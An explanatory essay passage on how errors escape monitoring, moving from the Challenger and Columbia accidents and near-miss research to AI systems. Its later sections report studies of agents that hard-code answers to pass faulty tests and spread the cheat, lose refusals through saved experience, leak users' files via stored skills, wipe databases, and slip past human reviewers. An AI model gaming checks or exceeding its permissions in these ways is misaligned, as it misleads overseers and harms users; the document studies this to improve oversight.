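Self-checks can still find many errors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that if vision were unreliable at random, people would form many inconsistent beliefs and soon notice. Likewise, if Roxanne's gauge had a loose wire, the needle might jump from a quarter to full while she was driving on the motorway. Watching for jumps isn't a no-lose investigation, because she doesn't know in advance that there won't be any.

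A steady error is harder to catch. Suppose Roxanne's fuel gauge reads "full" after each fill and then falls smoothly, but by only 0.8 litres for every litre the engine burns. She uses it to calculate that her car burns 6.4 litres per 100 kilometres, when the true figure is 8. Whenever she uses this estimate to predict the next reading, she gets it right.

If she always refuels when the gauge shows 15 litres, she never runs out, though she has less than 4 litres left each time. She would discover the error if she once let the reading fall to 12, because the engine would stop. She could also check the petrol pump's display, which would show 56 litres going into a tank that should have had room for only 45.

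Comparing readings with each other doesn't reveal an error they all share, as with the 23 carbon dioxide sensors in the first section. An error leaves no trace inside a system if it affects every reading in the same way and its consequences never reach anything the system records.

External tools can supply the missing comparison, as the petrol pump does for Roxanne. A language model can use a calculator, look up a fact or run its own code. But a tool checks only what someone uses it to check. A programmer who forgets that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees will probably also forget to test for it, and a model that writes its own tests could make the same mistake.

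For models that judge other models, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors against questions with known answers. The sample can be small. If a judge approves 30% of a model's wrong answers, an estimate from 100 randomly chosen wrong answers would usually be within about 9 percentage points of that rate. But if the "known" answers came from a similar model, they could contain the same mistakes the judge makes, and the comparison would miss them. The need for an outside standard is also one reason to have independent evaluators test AI systems.

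## How do organisations come to accept warning signs as normal?

An outside standard protects people only if they keep to it. When NASA began the space shuttle programme, its standard was that hot gas should never touch the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Over the next five years, gas repeatedly burned the seals during flights, and NASA kept raising the amount of damage it would accept. On 28 January 1986, a seal failed on the shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch. All seven people on board died.

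The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. People depart from a standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard. The accepted level of damage to the shuttle's O-rings moved in this way, much as a monitor's reference level moves when it follows a drift, but committees moved it deliberately and wrote down their reasons.

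### How NASA came to accept burned seals

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, about 0.28 inches thick, sealed each joint, and the secondary ring was there in case the primary one failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, responded as evidence against the joint built up:

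| Date | What engineers found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Under pressure, the joint opened when it should have closed | Thiokol kept the design |
| November 1981 | Hot gas had removed 0.053 inches of a primary ring | The next flight's top-level review did not hear of it |
| 1982 | The secondary ring might not seal once pressure rose | NASA stopped classing the joint as having a backup, then waived the rule that required one |
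| February 1984 | Two more primary rings had eroded | NASA accepted "some O-ring erosion" on future flights |
| January 1985 | Gas had got past primary rings on the coldest launch so far | Thiokol called this "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| June 1985 | A primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed | NASA restricted launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |

The 1984 decision relied on a calculation that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed, which left a margin of about 5%. The loss of 0.171 inches, in a nozzle joint, was nearly twice the calculated maximum. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, suggested to NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this loss should have made him doubt the same calculation for the joints between segments. NASA had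 instead blamed the leak test for passing a bad ring, and raised the test pressure.

The leak test was also damaging the seals. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rubber from hot gas. When NASA doubled the test pressure for the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12% to 56%, and at 200 pounds it was 88%. NASA and Thiokol knew about the connection, but at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. They accepted more damage in exchange for a more reliable test, which made sense only if the damage was harmless.

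By then, seal damage was routine. The Commission's flight records list burning, soot or other signs of hot gas at the seals on 2 of the first 8 flights whose boosters NASA recovered, and on 12 of the next 15.

The launch restriction of July 1985 should have forced a decision, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. In December, Thiokol asked to close the problem while its own task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked Thiokol's Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before *Challenger*'s launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy said the listing was an error, but because of it, nobody raised the restriction as an open problem in the readiness review.

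The reviews had an adaptive blind spot. Reviewers checked whether the latest damage fell within past experience, and every damaged flight that returned extended that experience. The process also tended to underestimate the danger. Some engineers did see it, so the blind spot was in the review process rather than in everyone who took part.

### The flights left off the chart

The night before the launch, NASA and Thiokol discussed whether cold weather could stop the seals from working. They looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53 to 75 °F, and saw no pattern. But they had left out the undamaged flights. With all 24 flights included, the Commission found a clear one. These figures are for the joints between segments:

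| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63 °F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66 °F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is below half a percent.

The leak test might explain some of this, because all four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure for these joints to 200 pounds. But only 2 of the 11 warm flights with the higher pressure had damage. Thiokol also had laboratory evidence from a 1985 test, in which a ring at 100 °F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 50 °F, which was still warmer than *Challenger*'s joint at about 31 °F, the ring lost contact and had not regained it after ten minutes.

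An organisation could make this mistake in analysing the data without any normalisation of deviance. However, NASA was no longer surprised by damaged seals, which may be why nobody had made the full comparison earlier.

### What did 24 safe flights prove?

The physicist Richard Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, described a huge disagreement about the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at 1 in 100,000. Before *Challenger*, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of that record under each estimate is

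0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.786 if the risk is 1 in 100

0.99999²⁴ ≈ 0.9998 if the risk is 1 in 100,000

The record is therefore 0.79 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. Someone who at first thought the two estimates equally likely should still have given the engineers' estimate a probability of 0.79/1.79, or about 44%. To lower that to 5%, NASA would have needed about 293 safe flights in a row, which would have taken almost 60 years at its average rate of about five flights a year.

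Damage is much stronger evidence than a safe landing. Suppose that half of all flights would have damaged seals if the risk were 1 in 100, but only a tenth would if it were 1 in 100,000. With these invented shares, one damaged flight multiplies the odds in favour of the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 by five. It would take about 160 safe flights to cancel that out. NASA treated a damaged flight that landed safely as a success, so it discounted the damage even though it was stronger evidence than the landing.

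Feynman thought officials were using history selectively. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought special care might reduce the failure rate to 1 in 100. NASA rejected such figures because they came from unmanned rockets, but it cited the past success of manned flights as evidence of safety.

Feynman also objected to NASA's claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three". NASA based this on erosion having reached only a third of the ring's radius, when a ring in a test failed only after being cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because its beams weren't supposed to crack at all.

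The loss of *Challenger* was 1,000 times more likely under the engineers' estimate than under the other, so this one accident raised the probability that the engineers' estimate was correct from 44% to 99.9%. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, before retiring the fleet in 2011.

### *Columbia* and the falling foam

NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint, and no later flight failed because of that joint. The second loss had a different physical cause but a similar history. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, again killing all seven people on board.

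The original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, but according to the accident board, foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. It often damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, which NASA replaced between flights, and over the years managers came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on at least six earlier flights. On one of them, three months before, it dented part of a booster, and managers decided not to class this as an anomaly they had to resolve before flying again.

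The board saw clear similarities to the *Challenger* accident. NASA had learned that burned O-rings were dangerous, but after a run of safe landings it still came to treat foam loss as ordinary, even though this violated its own design rules. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers did not pursue the request, partly because they thought foam could not do serious harm.

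BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* says that *Columbia* flew when people at NASA were reporting few near misses. It describes research by Peter Madsen, who found that NASA recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

### Do people treat a near miss as a success?

Experiments suggest that NASA's reaction was common. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck had helped to prevent a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and quite differently after a failure.

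In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley had students make risky choices themselves. The students planned a vehicle's daily operations using estimates of how likely its wheels were to be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

In a 2011 article for managers, Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen reported on a task in which participants operated a Mars rover. A sandstorm was likely, and driving through it carried a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About 75% of the participants who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms drove on, compared with 13% of the others.

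People in both groups said they believed the 40% figure, even though surviving three storms in a row was some evidence that the true risk was lower. A rover with a 40% risk would survive that many only 22% of the time. Doubting the figure could have made driving on reasonable, but Dillon and Tinsley conclude that a near miss makes people feel safer even if they don't lower their estimate of the risk.

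Experience doesn't stop people from judging decisions partly by their outcomes. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports on research in which pilots did this. They saw events that led to a close call in much the same way as events that ended well.

Near misses are ambiguous, which helps explain why organisations come to accept them. A safeguard may have prevented the accident, which is some evidence that it works, or luck may have prevented it, in which case the system is less safe than it looked. In 1985, the primary O-ring in a space shuttle booster's nozzle joint failed and the secondary ring held. NASA could see this as the backup working as intended, but the backup rings in the joints between booster segments were much less reliable.

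Organisations sometimes learn from near misses. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports a study by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley of American airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear sign of serious danger. An engine fire frightens people even if everyone lands safely, unlike a small dent from a piece of foam.

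### Getting better at the wrong thing

Success can also stop an organisation from looking for better methods. In a 1988 review of organisational learning, Barbara Levitt and James March called one form of this a competency trap. An organisation does well with an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and gets too little experience with a superior one to make it worth using.

Suppose a workshop produces 100 parts a week by its usual method. A new method would yield 60 in the first week and improve by 5 every week until it reached 140. A manager who tries it for a month sees 60, 65, 70 and 75 parts, and goes back to the old method. If the workshop had continued, it would have matched the old method's output in week 9, made up the lost production by the end of week 17, and then produced 40 extra parts every week.

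This differs from the hot stove effect because it doesn't depend on bad luck. The trial measures the workers' current performance accurately, but the manager needs to know how well they would do after practice. Practice with the old method makes the trap worse. If the workshop had already reached 130 parts a week, the new method would need 15 weeks to catch up, and few managers would wait that long for an extra 10 parts a week.

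Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, in its account of the airline study, says that success leads decision-makers to turn existing practices into routines and search less for improvements. NASA had a similar problem with its boosters. Each safe flight gave it more experience with the old joint and none with a redesigned one, although its engineers already had good reasons to want a redesign.

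The management theorist Chris Argyris distinguished between single-loop and double-loop learning. Single-loop learning means correcting deviations from a target, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on in a room that falls below 20 °C. Double-loop learning means asking whether 20 °C is the right target. Redesigning the booster joint corrected one fault, but NASA also needed to change how it decided which faults were acceptable.

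Questioning the target isn't enough, though. The self-zeroing thermostat in the first section had a second loop, which caused its error. NASA also revised its standards, by accepting more erosion. A revision is useful if it rests on evidence that the old standard was wrong, such as an understanding of why the erosion happened and what limits it. A string of safe landings was weak evidence that the old standard was too strict.

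### Schedule pressure and blocked dissent

Perhaps NASA's managers knew that the joint was dangerous and flew anyway to keep to the schedule. There is some evidence of pressure. Two managers told the Commission that NASA had waived the backup rule in 1983 so that a flight could go ahead a week later, but Michael Weeks, the official who signed the waiver, denied any connection. Grounding the shuttle would also have been expensive and embarrassing.

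But pressure alone doesn't explain why managers were so confident in the booster. Weeks said people in the programme considered it "one of the least worrisome things we had". He had an obvious reason to say so after the accident, but the earlier review documents show the same confidence. Pressure probably made managers more willing to accept weak arguments for flying, which were based on the safe flights.

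Another explanation is that the people who saw the danger could not get their warning to those who made the final decision. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recounts how Thiokol's engineers warned the night before the launch that cold could lead to disaster. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected their calls for a delay. The Commission found that those who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' opposition, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It also reported that nobody had invited NASA's safety staff to the discussion.

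We can partly test this explanation, because senior people did hear about the seals before that night. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on every known case of erosion. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. But the briefing also concluded that it was safe to keep flying, and NASA did. Better communication would therefore not have been enough in August, because the people sending the information had themselves come to accept the damage.

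Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had described the same problem in a memo three weeks earlier. He wrote that people had "mistakenly accepted" the idea of flying without fear of failure while they looked for a solution. He had changed his mind after the ring in the nozzle joint failed, and he warned that a failure in a joint between segments could kill people. Normalisation of deviance explains the years of acceptance well, but blocked dissent better explains why the launch went ahead after engineers objected.

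### Accepted faults that never caused an accident

A serious objection to the whole account is that researchers chose these cases because they ended in disaster. After an accident, investigators will usually find warnings that somebody accepted. But complex machines have many small faults, and organisations accept most of them without anything going wrong. If NASA accepted 200 anomalies and two caused disasters, both disasters would have followed an accepted warning, even though only 1% of accepted warnings led to disaster.

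Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for cracks in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines in much the same way as its rules for the seals. American aviation regulators counted any crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken blade. It then limited the running time of some blades to 1,375 seconds, although inspectors had already found a crack at that point. Even so, three engines ran for long periods with cracked blades, and none of those blades broke. A new design seemed to stop the cracking, and no main engine ever destroyed a shuttle.

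The safe outcome shows that an organisation's acceptance of a known fault is not enough to predict a disaster. The decision may still have been a bad one, and judging it by its outcome would repeat the mistake people make with near misses. To find out how much normalisation raises the risk, researchers would need to compare a random sample of accepted faults with similar faults that organisations fixed.

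The experiments avoid this problem because Dillon and Tinsley chose which participants would hear about near misses. The airline study also avoids much of it, because it wasn't limited to airlines after a disaster. Both support the psychological part of Vaughan's account, that people relax after escaping harm, but neither shows how often this leads to catastrophe.

### Organisations that stay alert

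Some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, began studying these organisations, which they called "high-reliability organisations". The group looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and found that people there treated small faults as signs of larger ones and let junior staff stop an operation.

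In one well-known story, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent airborne planes to bases on land while searching for the tool. The next day the seaman's superiors commended him at a formal ceremony, which gave everyone else on board a reason to report their own mistakes.

These cases show that long success doesn't have to produce complacency. But they have the opposite selection problem, because researchers chose them for their good records. An organisation with a 5% chance of a major accident every year still has a 60% chance of going ten years without one, so some organisations that look highly reliable may just have been lucky. Researchers would also need to know whether less reliable organisations had the same habits.

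An aircraft carrier's safety methods may not transfer easily to a programme like the space shuttle. A carrier's crew launches and lands planes many times a day, so it gets constant practice and sees many small errors, whereas the shuttle flew about five times a year. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that occasional accidents are unavoidable, however careful people are. Even then, an organisation can avoid adding to the danger by not treating each near miss as proof of safety.

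### Reliance on language models

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that companies are repeating this pattern with language models. In his account, they let unreliable models take important actions, usually nothing goes wrong, and over time they reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger is particularly worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. He also points to AI agents that have wiped a production database or formatted hard drives. Such failures support the claim that agents can be unreliable, but they don't show that companies lowered their standards because of past success. Companies may also have relaxed some checks because the models improved. Records of what each company checked, when it stopped and what tests it ran first would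 help separate the two explanations. The tests would need to include deliberate attacks, because safe performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence of how a model will behave when an attacker writes the input.

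## What unnoticed errors arise in AI systems that change after release?

If an AI system changes after release, the company running it can end up with a system it never tested, even with all its checks still in place. Developers often want these changes, since a system that learns from its work can get better at it. But this learning usually follows some measure of task success, so a system can become more useful while getting worse at something nobody measures.

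### How a released system changes

The most familiar change is to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI replaced the weights when it updated GPT-4o. Researchers have also built models that update their own weights by inventing tasks and practising on them.

Many current products are agents, which combine a language model with software that lets it run commands, browse the web or edit files. An agent can change even if its weights don't, because its behaviour also depends on its context, the text the model receives with each request. An agent with a memory saves notes on past tasks, and its software adds the most relevant ones to the context of a new task. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent's output as

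y = π([x; M(x)])

Here π is the model, x is the new task and M(x) is the set of notes the software retrieves for that task. A safety test done before the agent starts work evaluates π while M is still empty.

Agents can also write their own tools, rewrite the workflow that divides a job into steps, or pick up behaviour from other agents whose work they read. When an agent's context gets too long, the software compresses it, and the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that this can silently erase safety rules the agent received at the start of a job. A summary that keeps only what the current task needs will tend to drop a rule that hasn't come up yet.

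Some products already learn this way. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, comes with a background review that turns finished work into skills, which are saved procedures for later tasks. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw can also load skills. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) connected all four agents to methods that write new skills automatically.

### Learning to act and forgetting to refuse

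Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how self-directed learning affects safety. Their clearest result came from a coding agent that worked on a standard collection of software bugs for three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. They gave it 160 requests to write malicious programs before and after this work. It refused 99.4% of them at first, but only 54.4% once it could use the saved strategies. The share of requests that yielded harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

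Fixing bugs gives an agent no practice in refusing, so its bug-fixing score couldn't have revealed the decline in refusals.

In another experiment, an optimiser rewrote an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to improve its score on programming exercises. The researchers kept the version with the best score, which was less safe than the original and refused 5.6% of the malicious requests instead of 36.3%. This workflow looked harmless because it only had the model write three answers and then combined them into one. But the combining step could favour the most detailed answer, which for a malicious request may also be the most harmful.

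The score itself can also lead a system to learn the wrong behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers gave. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds but had collapsed by round 60. In between, it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began treating refunds as a way to earn high ratings. A manager who watched only the ratings would have had no reason to worry. The simulation was small, with ten test questions, so other agents may not change so abruptly.

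Reusing tools caused a different problem. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless task and then reuse it on one where security mattered. For example, a program that unpacks ordinary archives may also unpack one that an attacker has designed to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The tool's success on the first task did not reveal this risk.

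A saved procedure can become unsuitable even if it doesn't change. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes "skill shadowing", in which an agent keeps using a procedure that once worked after its surroundings or goals have changed. A library designed to make reuse easy doesn't retest the procedure before each use.

Models that updated their own weights also became gradually less safe over 200 steps of training. Brief extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

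### Why harmless experience can do harm

Zhao and colleagues gave agents experience of harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful requests. The agents became less safe in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three safety tests. For instance, a web agent running GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests before it had any experience and 50% afterwards.

A longer context alone can degrade a model's performance, so the researchers also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The rate then stayed at 38%, compared with 51% for an agent that had built up its notes as it worked. The higher rate was evidently due to the content of the notes. Notes on successful tasks describe how to get things done but not when to stop.

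Part of the increase reflects greater skill more than greater willingness to do harm. In a simulated household, between 18% and 39% of the newly unsafe cases, depending on the model, arose mainly because the agent had learned from the notes how to format its commands properly, so it could complete harmful tasks that it had previously failed to complete.

Zhao and colleagues saw no sign of recovery as experience accumulated. Adding examples of refusals to the memory made the agents safer but also made them refuse harmless requests. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that an error in memory may reinforce itself, because an agent can act on a mistaken note and save the result as new experience.

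### Do performance scores reveal the decline?

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for writing skills, measuring both usefulness on harmless tasks and harm on malicious ones. Usefulness rose in 15 combinations and harm rose in 17, so at least 11 became both more useful and more harmful. A company that compared them on usefulness alone would have missed the increase in harm.

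The harm could also outlast the malicious request. In one example, a user asks an agent to write a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard set-up. Much later, someone else asks for the standard set-up, and the agent leaks that person's files too. In 15 of the 21 combinations, some harm carried over into a new session that contained only harmless requests.

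The test was hard for these agents because nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious. All four products ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so we can learn little from the results about how Claude Code or Codex would behave with their makers' own models. But *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) found that unsafe changes can arise without an attacker. Its agents had instructions to preserve the authorisation rules, and nobody had tampered with their memories. The procedure for choosing between versions then determined whether a fault stayed in use.

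Even an accurate measure of ability can hide large losses if it is averaged across copies of an agent. Suppose ten copies learn separately, and nine improve by 5 points while one loses 30. The average rises by 1.5. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports this kind of pattern, with severe losses concentrated in a few copies' histories. Its safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that agents adopted from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of improvements they missed rose from zero to 16.5%.

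The choice of test tasks can also hide errors. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lost old abilities as they adapted, and criticised earlier research for scoring agents only on their progress on new tasks. An agent that forgets how to do last year's work can appear to improve every month if it is tested only on this year's tasks.

All of these results come from laboratories, where researchers chose the tasks and often made them difficult. They show that a performance score can hide a loss of safety, but not how often this happens to people's agents at work.

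### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can change without a memory of its own by learning from what its teammates have just done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with six commercial models and about 20,000 agents, and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, and an automatic check labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests.

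These are the results for the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

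Rejection helped, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated, even though the AI reviewer had approved only one of the 172 cheats. Vaid suggests this is because an accepted cheat looks like permission, but any cheat, even a rejected one, supplies a method. No correct program could pass the faulty test, so the cheat might be the only example in the record of how to pass it.

In one experiment, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and gave them no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents who worked alone and were given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

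The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect did not carry over to the new agent.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. When the planted honest agents stayed silent, cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when they gave warnings, it was held to 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the spread was not permanent.

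A manager who tracked the share of accepted programs would have mistaken cheating for improvement, because every successful cheat raised that share. Testing agents one at a time before release wouldn't have helped much either, since only 7% cheated alone.

The result may not hold for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and about 80% of the agents in the study ran on a single model. The study also used only programming problems with one impossible test.

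There are some signs of similar behaviour outside these experiments. tbreak reports that in a DeepMind study of agents that wrote mathematical proofs, one agent's exploit spread through a shared library and helped the group clear its last 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but had no way to stop it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board. The agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so it isn't clear how much they learned from each other.

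### People miss more when errors become rare

Human overseers could catch some of the errors that the scores miss, but they adapt to the system too. One reason is that a good system leaves them few errors to find, and people miss a higher share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect as well.

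Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute most of these misses to people being reluctant to report rare targets, rather than less able to recognise them. Feedback may add to this reluctance, because repeatedly being told that "nothing there" was correct teaches people to expect nothing. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses to wandering attention.

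Suppose the same rates applied to someone checking an agent's work. If 500 of 1,000 results were wrong, the checker would miss 35 errors. If the agent improved until only 10 were wrong, the checker would miss 3. The improved agent is still much safer, but its undetected errors have become only about 12 times rarer, while its errors as a whole have become 50 times rarer. A company that assumed the miss rate stayed at 7% would overestimate its protection.

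### How people review AI agents

Most agent errors are also harder to see than a weapon in a suitcase. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch them by reviewing finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory with 36 people supervising a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants had instructions explaining that these checks covered only basic functions, but they still missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

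A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between, though these samples are small. Participants also caught more defects in the second half of the study (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

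Evidence from actual use suggests the same but is harder to interpret. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in open-source projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

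This trust may have been justified. The agents' developers updated them during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved. If it did, approving more of it with fewer comments could be sensible.

Reviewers can't easily tell which explanation is right. A reviewer who checks less carefully finds fewer errors, so the agent looks more reliable, which seems to justify checking even less. This is an adaptive blind spot because the reviewer's adjustment removes the evidence that would correct it.

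People may also review an agent's code carefully but pay less attention to its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved some of its actions, such as running commands or reading files, without a close look. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. However, Wu and colleagues also cite Claude Code usage records in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Some people may be changing how they supervise rather than ceasing to supervise.

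### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

An attentive overseer still needs the skill to recognise a mistake. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study of four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

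The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The two groups of patients differed in sex ratio and in how many were sedated. The researchers adjusted for some differences, but they didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation could have contributed. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas as before.

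A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors improved while using the AI, and after its removal their results did not differ significantly from those at the start.

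The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. The Norwegian one left out the smallest polyps, which may be the easiest to overlook. Its doctors had stopped using the AI, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Its margin of error for experienced doctors is also consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but researchers have not yet established that it happens.

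If doctors do become worse at finding adenomas without AI, a clinic's usual statistics could hide the decline. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8 percentage points. Suppose a clinic starts at the Polish rate of 28.4% and uses AI for half its patients. With AI, its doctors find adenomas in 36.4% of patients, but their unaided rate falls to 22.4%. The overall rate would be 29.4%, slightly better than before. The clinic would notice the decline only if it counted the unaided examinations separately.

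## What can monitoring of a changing AI system establish?

Monitoring can establish an upper limit on how often the examined versions of a system make recognisable errors. Whether it reveals a hidden error depends on the test. The clinic, for example, could notice its doctors' decline only by counting unaided colonoscopies separately.

Each way of hiding an error has a test that can expose it, and each test rests on an assumption:

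| How the error stays hidden | Test that can reveal it | What the test assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback comes only from chosen options | Try some rejected options at random | Somebody can bear the losses and observe the results |
| Relevant data seem irrelevant | Break the results down by features nobody tracks | The records include the feature that matters |
| The system's assumptions exclude the truth | Vary its actions and compare results with forecasts | The variation reaches cases where the assumptions fail |
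| The standard of normal follows the fault | Run frozen probes and compare with the first version | The first version was sound, and the probes still resemble real use |
| A controller cancels the symptoms | Record the controller's effort | Somebody knows how much effort is normal |
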